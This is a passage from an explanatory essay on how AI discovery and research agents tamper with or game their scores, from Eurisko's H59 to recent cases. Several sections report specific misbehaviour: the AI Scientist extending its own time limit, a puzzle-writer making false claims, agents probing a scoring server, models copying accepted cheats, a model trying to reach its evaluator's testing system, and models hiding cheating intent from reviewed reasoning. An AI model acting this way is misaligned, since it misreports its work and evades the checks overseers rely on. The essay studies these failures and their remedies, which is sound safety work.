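This could have happened by chance. Suppose one kernel in a thousand escapes the check by accident and appears 50 times as fast as the original, while no working kernel is more than twice as fast. Any such false success would rank above every working kernel. The chance of at least one is 63 per cent after 1,000 attempts and over 99 per cent after 5,000.

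### A longer time limit

*The AI Scientist* (2024), which describes Sakana's system for writing whole research papers, names AM as one of the system's forerunners. The system could edit the code of its own experiments, and its developers limited each run to two hours. When some experiments exceeded the limit, the system edited the code to extend it to four hours instead of making the experiments faster. In another run, it added a command that made the script start itself repeatedly until it crashed.

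Neither change altered a score. A longer time limit makes an experiment more likely to finish, so it could have helped the resulting paper, but the developers report no case in which the system altered a review or a result. They had not selected or trained the system on how long its experiments ran. They noticed the changes while watching its runs, and considered the attempts easy to spot and patch. Jeff Clune, who worked on the AI Scientist, also co-wrote *AI Finds A Way*, so this account is first-hand but not independent.

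The system has since produced a paper that passed peer review for a machine-learning workshop, but *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) says that the system does not consistently meet even workshop standards.

A more serious breach followed in July 2026, when two OpenAI models got out of the company's isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data. According to NDTV's *Leading AI Models Cheat But Don't See It As Wrongdoing*, OpenAI's own analysis found that the models were looking for answers to a cybersecurity problem. The FunSearch program, by contrast, had changed an answer.

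### False descriptions

A system that can't change its score directly may still be able to mislead whatever produces that score. Dharna and colleagues describe ACES, a program that fills an archive with many types of programming puzzles. One language model writes each puzzle, and another reads the code and labels the skills needed to solve it. The label determines the puzzle's place in the archive, and the goal is to fill as many places as possible.

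In one trial, the researchers cut the starting archive to three puzzles. The first model began to put false comments at the top of its code, for example that a puzzle needed tree traversal when the code was a simple script unrelated to trees. The second model copied these claims into its labels. The archive filled up and looked varied, but much of it was irrelevant code.

This failure is the most like H59's, because a false line of text about the work determined its rating. But H59 could write to the official list itself, while the puzzle writer depended on another model to copy its claim.

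Rainbow Teaming searched for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers. It repeatedly altered prompts and kept those whose answers a scoring model rated most likely to be unsafe. Some altered prompts were so strange that the scoring model mistook safe answers for unsafe ones. The search favored these prompts, and the developers found their archive full of attacks that didn't work, even though no false claims had been made.

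### Agents scored on alignment research

A 2026 Anthropic study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, is closer to real research. Its agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and built on the results to work out how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each with its own workspace and access to a shared forum and a separate server that scored its results.

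The score was the "performance gap recovered". As Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* explains, it is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it reaches its full ability:

score = (result − weak model's result) / (strong model's best result − weak model's result)

For example, suppose the weak model gets 60 per cent of answers right and the strong model could get 80. If the agents' method gets the strong model to 75, the score is 15/20, or 0.75. The agents scored 0.97 and beat the human researchers by a wide margin, according to OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026). The Decoder reports that the gain disappeared when Anthropic tried the result in production.

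The agents also gamed the score. *Claude AARs Beat Humans on Alignment, Fail in Production*, a second-hand summary, gives the most specific account. One agent guessed the most common answer to maths problems, another probed the scoring server for the correct labels, and a third ran code directly. None of them altered the score itself, but guessing the most common answer is measure gaming, since it can raise the score without teaching anyone how to supervise a stronger model.

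The failure in production doesn't prove that the 0.97 came from cheating, because a method can work without cheating on the tasks used to develop it and still fail elsewhere. Anthropic evidently knew about the tricks and could have excluded them from the result, but it could not have detected them from the score alone.

### H59 beside the modern cases

| Case | Could it write to the score? | Selected or trained on the score? | Who noticed, and how? |
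|---|---|---|---|
| H59 | Yes, through the lists of discoverers | Selected | Lenat, who couldn't explain a Worth of 999 |
| FunSearch | In effect, by changing the stored answer | Selected | Its developers |
| AI CUDA Engineer | No, but it escaped the check of correctness | Selected | Outside users, who ran the kernels |
| AI Scientist | No, it edited its time limit | Neither | Its developers, who watched its runs |
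| ACES | No, it misdescribed puzzles to the labelling model | The archive kept puzzles by label | Its developers, in a trial with a tiny archive |
| Rainbow Teaming | No, it found prompts that the scoring model misjudged | Selected | Its developers, who found useless prompts in the archive |
| Anthropic's research agents | No, but one probed the server for answers | No sign of either, but agents saw scores and tried again | Anthropic |

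H59 had unusually free access, since Eurisko's heuristics could edit almost everything. In *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), perhaps the modern system most like Eurisko, coding agents rewrite their own code, and the program keeps an archive of promising versions to use as parents for new ones. The agents can't change the code that maintains the archive or chooses the parents.

People discovered both H59 and the false kernels because their scores, a Worth of 999 and a hundredfold speed-up, were high enough to prompt a closer look. A kernel with a false gain of 20 per cent would have attracted less attention.

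These stories can't show how common tampering is, because Dharna and colleagues chose their 26 accounts for being surprising, and uneventful runs rarely get written up.

### How often do agents cheat?

Several groups now measure this directly, though they use "cheating" or "reward hacking" for a wider range of behaviour than score tampering. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It tested 20 models and reports the share of runs in which each cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The two highest rates below and those for the Claude models come from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

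| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, and Google's models alone range from 8 to 63 per cent, so not every capable model cheats often.

It is less clear what the percentages count. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, lists tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. This is bad work but not score tampering, and the published average doesn't separate the two.

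CheatBench, a test by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, produces much higher rates. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports rates of 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 39 for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 75 for Gemini and DeepSeek, and 78 for Grok. 24tv.ua's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ* reports an earlier set of results in which OpenAI's Astra had the lowest rate, at 48 per cent. That is far above the 0.8 per cent that Gray Swan found, though the two may have tested different versions of Astra.

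Much of the difference probably comes from the design of CheatBench, which leaves a file with the answer within the agent's reach and doesn't forbid using it. People would disagree about whether reading such a file is cheating or just using the available material. Cheating rates also vary widely by type of task, which a single percentage for a model hides. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated on 5 per cent of CheatBench's game tasks and on all of its tasks involving complex reports and knowledge questions.

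The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in tests with explicit rules. Models had to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer network without leaving the permitted area. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it tested tried to break the rules in at least some runs. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1 per cent of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often.

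AISI had accidentally made one task impossible, and the model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own testing system. The attempt set off a security alarm and failed, but it is the clearest recent example of a model trying to access the system testing it.

All these rates depend on someone recognising a cheat. AISI used a language model to read the records of each run and treats its figures as a minimum. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that both human inspection and language-model judges can be unreliable, and instead builds detectable shortcuts into the tasks. Use of those shortcuts can be detected reliably, but the test then measures cheating in a situation the tester set up.

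None of these tests measures how often an agent falsifies its own research. The nearest thing is RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* recounts METR's finding that some models, especially OpenAI's o3 from 2025, often exploited the test environment instead of doing the intended work. One task was to make a training script run faster, which is close to what the AI CUDA Engineer did. By contrast, an agent testing its own scientific hypothesis may have no faulty test to exploit, but there may also be no correct answer that would reveal a false result.

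### How cheating spreads between agents

Research agents increasingly work in teams and read one another's results, as Anthropic's nine agents did on their forum. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested what happens when one of those results was obtained by cheating. The study included 17 experiments and 20,111 agents, counting each model session that submitted work as one agent and counting it again in each round. It used six commercial models, but about 80 per cent of the sessions ran on gpt-5.6-luna.

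Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which required a wrong answer, so a correct program would always fail it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if the task was impossible. If an agent's program passed the faulty test, the agent had almost certainly cheated. Language models that didn't know the experimental condition then checked the suspected cases.

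Seven per cent of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file of submissions, where those that passed the tests were labelled "accepted". In the first round, 33 per cent cheated even though the file was still empty. The cause was a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty file but not the sentence.

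In later rounds, 94 per cent of agents that saw an accepted cheat cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect. Vaid hadn't assigned these records at random, and a problem that is hard to cheat on would produce both honest records and honest successors. A later experiment that planted the cheats is cleaner:

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
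|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The effect is still very large. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Other Claude models may behave differently, since Vaid cites a study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

Approval explains part of the spread. In one experiment, agents saw the same cheat with different labels, and 96 per cent cheated when it was marked as accepted. The figure fell to 68 per cent when the record also showed that an audit had reversed the decision. Rejection did not reliably prevent cheating, since a rejected cheat still shows how to pass a test that no honest program can pass. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

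Cheating also spread without any labels. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. The share of cheats rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over the next three rounds. It was 44 per cent among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2 per cent among the others.

Cheating carried over to new problems only under some conditions. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70 per cent of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. On the networks' second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

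Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* objects that such artificial tasks can show whether models exploit a bad specification without showing what we need to know about ordinary work. But teams of research agents normally share a record of scored attempts, and scoring code often contains mistakes. The experiments give good reason to expect one agent's trick to spread in such a team, though the rates could be very different.

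Nothing in Eurisko corresponds to this, because its heuristics could not pick up a trick by reading about it.

### Is H59 a fair comparison?

There is a serious case against comparing today's agents with H59. H59 came from alteration and selection, and nothing in it represented Lenat's purposes or its own rating. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of rules, examinations and people who get round them. They can represent what the person who set a task wants, so their cheating may be quite different from H59's.

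The evidence for such representations is good. In one CheatBench task, Anthropic's Opus failed seven times to design a protein and then came across a file with another agent's results. It wrote that it should not look at or copy the file, and then opened it. AISI also recorded models considering whether an action would count as cheating and then taking it.

How a task describes cheating also matters. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which a model learned to cheat on programming tasks, then began to deceive and sabotage in other situations. It did so much less when the training instructions said that cheating was allowed. By contrast, H59 would have turned out the same whatever Lenat had written about cheating.

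Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a related experiment from August 2026. Researchers at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most exploitable tasks they could find. It cheated freely on graded tasks but behaved no worse than the ordinary model elsewhere, still refusing, for instance, to help with a terrorist plot. They could get it to help with such requests by telling it that it would be graded and placing a visible grader in its surroundings. Its training had apparently tied the misbehaviour to the presence of a grader.

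However, a program can behave differently under test without understanding that it is being tested. Dharna and colleagues retell a 2001 experiment with small self-copying programs. The researchers tested every mutant separately and discarded any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because programs had evolved that stopped copying when they received the inputs used in the test. Selection had favored this behavior, though the programs had no language and no concept of an experimenter.

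It is often impossible to tell whether a model represented a particular cheat as forbidden, even from what it writes about its own behaviour. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning and, when asked later, described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules.

The explanation of H59's success still holds despite these objections. H59's Worth rose because the rating depended on a record that H59 could change, and because Eurisko favored whatever had a high rating. FunSearch shows that the same thing can happen when a language model writes the candidates. Reinforcement learning can also establish a cheat, because it strengthens behaviour that led to a reward, and a cheat that passes the check earns the same reward as real success. In either case, the cheat can become established whether or not anything in the system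 represents it as a cheat.

H59 is a much poorer guide to what happens next. It could cheat in only one way and would have kept doing so until someone deleted it. A trained model can follow a rule against cheating, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in Vaid's experiments, or it can start cheating on other graded tasks too. It can also learn to hide its cheating. In a 2025 study that Vaid cites, developers penalised models for written reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. Under strong training, the models kept cheating but stopped writing down the intention.

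## Does putting the scorer out of reach solve the problem?

Putting the scorer out of reach solves part of the problem. Lenat's protected layer could stop a heuristic like H59 from raising its own Worth, as long as the layer also covered the lists of discoverers. But it would not stop a program from getting a high score for poor work without touching the scorer.

### Three faults with different remedies

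A score can mislead because the program tampers with it or games it, or because the score measures the wrong thing.

H59 tampered, since its Worth rose only because of the false entries it made in the record.

Exploiting loopholes in the Traveller war game was gaming to the organisers, who wanted believable space battles, but not to Lenat, who wanted to win. Locking the simulator would have made no difference, because Eurisko didn't need to alter it.

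AM produced trivial concepts mostly because its rules measured the wrong thing. Its repeated work on the empty set could be called gaming, since AM kept taking a step that its rules rated highly. Lenat added a patch against such loops, but it did not fix the larger problem, that the rules did not predict which new concepts would turn out to matter.

### An agent that can alter its own inputs

H59 did not plan, but much of the theory of score tampering concerns agents that do. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what an ideal planner would do if it could change what it observes. Everything the planner sees first passes through a "delusion box", a small program that it can rewrite. The planner can leave the box alone and see the world as it is, or make the box show something else.

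They considered four agents with different aims. All four are mathematical idealisations that no computer could run.

| What the agent maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|
| A reward that arrives with its observations | Sets the reward permanently to the maximum |
| Reaching a goal defined by what it observes | Shows itself the goal achieved, if that is quicker than achieving it |
| Correct predictions of what it will observe next | Shows itself something easy to predict |
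| Knowledge of its environment | Does not rely on the box |

The argument about the reward-seeking agent takes only a few lines. Rewards run from 0 to 1. Let P be the agent's estimate of the probability that it has such a box, and r the average reward it expects if it has one but doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), because the agent could at best earn the full reward in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box once

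P > 1 / (2 − r)

If honest work earns 0.5, an agent that is 67 per cent sure the box exists will pursue it, and less confidence may be enough. If honest work earns 0.9, the figure is 91 per cent. An agent that does well honestly may hold out for longer, but it will always pursue the box once it is confident enough that the box exists.

The goal-seeking agent is the most relevant to Lenat's remedy. The test of whether it has reached its goal stays fixed, and the agent changes only the evidence the test receives, much as H59 did.

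The knowledge-seeking agent looks encouraging for research systems because it avoids the box, since it can't learn about the world outside from observations it made up itself. But it seeks out whatever it finds hardest to predict, so a stream of random digits might attract it as much as an experiment would. Its measure could therefore be the wrong one for science even though the agent doesn't tamper with it.

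Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. Under certain conditions, the best reward-seeking agent behaved exactly like one whose only aim was to keep its code intact. It could already give itself the maximum reward, so the only remaining threat was a change to its code.

### Removing the reason to tamper

One response is to build stronger defences around the scorer. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues doubt that this will work indefinitely, because a capable enough agent may find a way around most defences. They look for designs that give the agent no reason to tamper.

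They distinguish between changing the reward function, which calculates the score, and changing the information it receives. They also accept that tampering and gaming overlap, since they describe feeding the scorer false information as a special kind of gaming.

Their example is a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds towards a goal area. The agent is meant to collect diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly starts out rewarding rocks. A user on one square corrects the mistake if the agent passes. Two other squares let the agent switch the reward for each kind of object between −1 and +1. An ordinary reward-maximising agent sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything.

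An agent that instead judges all its plans by its current reward function gains nothing by changing that function to give higher rewards later. However, if it foresees that a new function would change its later behaviour, it has a reason to protect the old one, so it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues therefore also describe an agent that ignores this change in behaviour when it plans. It neither avoids the user nor visits the switches, and it ends up collecting diamonds.

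Another design treats the user's corrections as evidence of what the user wants, and the agent goes straight to the user to find out. But it might seek information in unwelcome ways, such as interrogating the user, and if it has the wrong idea of how people give corrections, it may ignore a good one.

In a second version of the grid, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. The remedy is to base the reward on the agent's estimate of where the diamonds are, not on the latest image. The agent has to keep track of the real diamonds to predict what it will see once the pictures come off, so the pictures don't increase its reward. This works only if the reward function interprets the estimate correctly.

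These results depend on assumptions that may fail in practice, such as the assumption that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. They would also have done little about H59, because removing the reason to tamper only works on a program that acts for reasons. Where selection can preserve an accidental trick, keeping the record out of the program's reach is still the more direct protection. Everitt and colleagues also say that their designs do not settle how to specify a good reward function.

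### Goodhart's law

That open problem has been familiar in economics since 1975, when Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

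In the regressional variant, the measure is only loosely related to the goal, so the highest scores depend heavily on other things that affect the measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. In the extremal variant, the relationship between the measure and the goal holds in ordinary cases but fails in unusual ones. AM's rule about new derivations resembles this, since it worked well for multiplication but not for the empty set.

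The causal variant arises when the measure and the goal are correlated but raising the measure doesn't raise the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example in which informative answers tend to be both longer and better. A system rewarded for length will then write longer answers that are no better.

In the adversarial variant, something manipulates the measure. The 2022 paper left this out of its experiments because models at the time were not powerful enough to do it. Models now are, as one showed when it tried to reach the UK AI Security Institute's own testing system.

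Of the four variants, only the adversarial one requires interfering with the measure, and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) defines even that one broadly enough to include gaming. Protecting the scorer therefore helps with only part of that variant.

### A worked example

Suppose a program has an hour to prove theorems, and its score is the number of new theorems that a proof checker accepts. The checker never makes a mistake and runs on a separate machine that the program can't alter. An original theorem takes 30 minutes to prove and is worth 10 points to mathematicians. A trivial variant, such as "17 + 0 = 17", takes one minute and is worth nothing. All these numbers are invented.

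| Original theorems | Trivial variants | Score | Value to mathematicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 20 |
| 1 | 30 | 31 | 10 |
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

Any process that favours higher scores will push the program down the table. The value falls to zero even though every theorem is true and every entry in the record is accurate.

Trying to fix the problem by changing what earns points leads back to the question of what makes a result worth having, which AM's rules were supposed to answer. Points for longer proofs would encourage padding, and points for novelty would require a definition of novelty that excludes "18 + 0 = 18".

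Value can also fall when a program only picks the best-rated candidates from a fixed supply. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true value and ξ is the error. They study how the average G among candidates with M above a threshold m changes as m rises.

If value and error are unrelated and follow bell curves, and value varies more than error, raising the threshold keeps helping. When the variance of the value is four times that of the error, each further rise in a high threshold raises the average real value of the candidates that pass by about four fifths as much. The measure gets worse at ranking the few candidates that remain, but they are still very good.

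The result is quite different if the candidates with the largest errors tend to be those with the least value. In one such case, where very large errors are also fairly common, the average value for a high threshold is approximately

(η / m)<sup>b − 1</sup>

Here η is the smallest possible error, and b describes how quickly large errors become rare. With b = 3, doubling an already high threshold cuts the average value to a quarter. The best-rated candidates are then nearly worthless, even though nobody has tampered with the ratings.

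*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) had already shown that the danger depends on how common very large errors are. The later paper adds that the link between error and value also matters. In its bad case, making large errors rarer makes the value fall faster. Nobody knows which of these patterns fits ratings of research ideas, because finding out would require knowing the true value of many ideas, including those that nobody pursued.

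### What coded evaluators secure

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, is a good practical test of external checks. As in FunSearch, language models rewrite the programs, and evaluation code written by people runs and scores each version. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) gives an example from geometry in which the evolving program outputs a set of centres. The evaluator rejects malformed answers, calculates the radius the centres allow and returns that radius as the score.

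The result is an explicit object that anyone can recheck, regardless of how the program found it or what the program recorded about its own role. This is a great improvement on Eurisko's lists of discoverers.

The evaluator can still have gaps. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which used AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems, reports a "cheating phenomenon" in which the system exploited loopholes in how a problem was set up. Some evaluators, for example, tested a condition only at separate points when it had to hold everywhere. Suppose a function must never be negative, and the evaluator checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function cos(20πx) passes because it equals 1 at each of those points, even though it equals −1 halfway between them. In other cases the system exploited unreliable answers from cheap language models.

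Neither trick requires changing the evaluator. The remedy is a better test, and the paper concludes that the choice of verifier is critical to the quality of what the system finds. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* says mathematicians must design scores that "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics". They also have to turn the resulting examples into general statements and prove them, which AlphaEvolve did not do in those experiments.

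### What proof checkers secure

A proof checker leaves less room for such tricks. It accepts a proof only if every step follows, so it gives no partial credit for getting closer and doesn't judge a general claim by a few cases. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) treats acceptance by a reliable checker as strong grounds for believing a result. Someone still has to read the formal statement and check that it means what people think it means, because the checker will also accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

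The same paper points out that this approach works only in fields that have evaluators, such as algorithms, proofs and code. Lenat reached a similar conclusion in 1983. He thought exobiology, the study of life beyond Earth, was ideally unexplored but unsuitable for a discovery program, which would have no way to test its ideas.

He also saw a limit to simulators. A program that experiments in a simulation of Newton's physics might rediscover Newton's laws, or Lagrange's version of them, but not Einstein's. Preventing the program from changing the simulator would make this worse in one respect, because the program could never correct the simulator's errors, and any true idea that contradicted the simulator would count as a failure.

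*EPOCH* (2026) leaves the checking to specialist tools and adds rules for which candidates a search may keep as discoveries and what support each claim needs. A similar rule for credit would have stopped H59. But evidence that a claim is true doesn't show that it was worth investigating.

### True, but is it interesting?

This gap led to a public dispute in September 2026. On 8 September OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* reports that the work took 88 hours and thousands of AI agents. Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods* notes that the 166-page paper contains little of the explanation mathematicians normally provide.

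Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Famous problems were useful, they say, because a solution was a sure sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified those ideas, ideally until students could learn them from a textbook. The signatories fear that companies racing to solve problems as a benchmark will produce answers faster than anyone can discuss and simplify the ideas behind them.

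This is Goodhart's law applied to mathematics, and it fits the causal variant well. Insight used to produce both the solution and the progress that followed, so a solution found without insight may not bring that progress. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who signed the declaration, compares getting such a solution to being airdropped on the summit of Everest instead of climbing it. The declaration contains no evidence that understanding has already declined, though a few months would hardly be enough time to tell.

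A proof checker can't settle disputes over credit either. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on related equations with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. He accused OpenAI of copying their approach after word of it spread. OpenAI denied having had access to their work.

Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agreed with much of the declaration but didn't sign it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), he describes a spectrum from mathematicians who solve problems in order to understand to those whose goal is solving problems, with understanding as a means. He thinks mathematics has benefited from having both. Jacob Tsimerman, who won the medal in 2026, belongs near the problem-solving end. He most loves solving hard problems and being the first to do it, according to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026).

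Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains two sharper replies. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand, and that no individual can absorb the whole proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which runs to thousands of pages. This shows that a community can divide understanding among its members, but not that it can do without understanding. Nguyen's stronger argument is that if mathematics is valuable for finding out what is true, understanding is partly a luxury. As with Eurisko's fleet, whether the score is wrong then depends on what people want from it.

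M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding is the goal but says university departments have long rewarded paper and citation counts instead. He thinks it would be strange to build such institutions and then blame machines for producing output efficiently. On this view, the measure was faulty before AI, but people worked too slowly to exploit it very far.

### Who should choose the questions?

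The case for leaving the choice to people is that research serves their purposes, and that choosing well may take most of the effort. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis describes a theorem of his own that he knew was true and straightforward to prove as soon as he thought of it. The hard part was sensing that something like it ought to exist and finding the definitions that made it easy to state. AM attempted something close to this, and current judges look weakest at it. In Gangloff's tests, a language model did little better than chance at picking out important definitions.

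Human choice also has drawbacks. It is slow, and people overlook things. Lenat would have dropped the highly composite numbers if AM hadn't kept working on them. People also adapt their choices to their tools. In the earlier Leiden Declaration, mathematicians warned that AI could encourage researchers to crowd into problems that suit it and neglect others, according to Geo News' *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026). Leaving the choice to people also doesn't settle who chooses. People at AI companies chose the famous problems that the Fields medallists complain about.

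The case for learned or self-chosen objectives rests largely on scale. A system that considers thousands of ideas an hour needs its own way to rate them, since no panel of experts could keep up. Learned ratings can help a great deal, as the evolved measures did for FERMAT. Human judgement also may not remain better than AI's for long. The mathematics magazine Plus reports that Tsimerman expects AI to become superhuman at mathematics within a few years, including at proposing conjectures and insightful definitions.

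An objective learned from examples, such as textbook theorems or highly cited papers, is tied to those examples, and a system that pursues it hard will also exploit its errors. A system that chooses its own objective avoids copying old standards, but then nothing outside the system shows when it has gone wrong. AM, for example, rated its work on the empty set very highly.

Much depends on how soon someone would discover that a rating was wrong. If a program is choosing which of a hundred intermediate steps to try on the way to a stated theorem, a proof checker can expose a bad choice within hours, so people have little reason to interfere. When the program is choosing which new definition deserves a year of work, the test is whether mathematicians later find the definition useful. People still need to be involved in that choice, and they need time to study what the program has produced.
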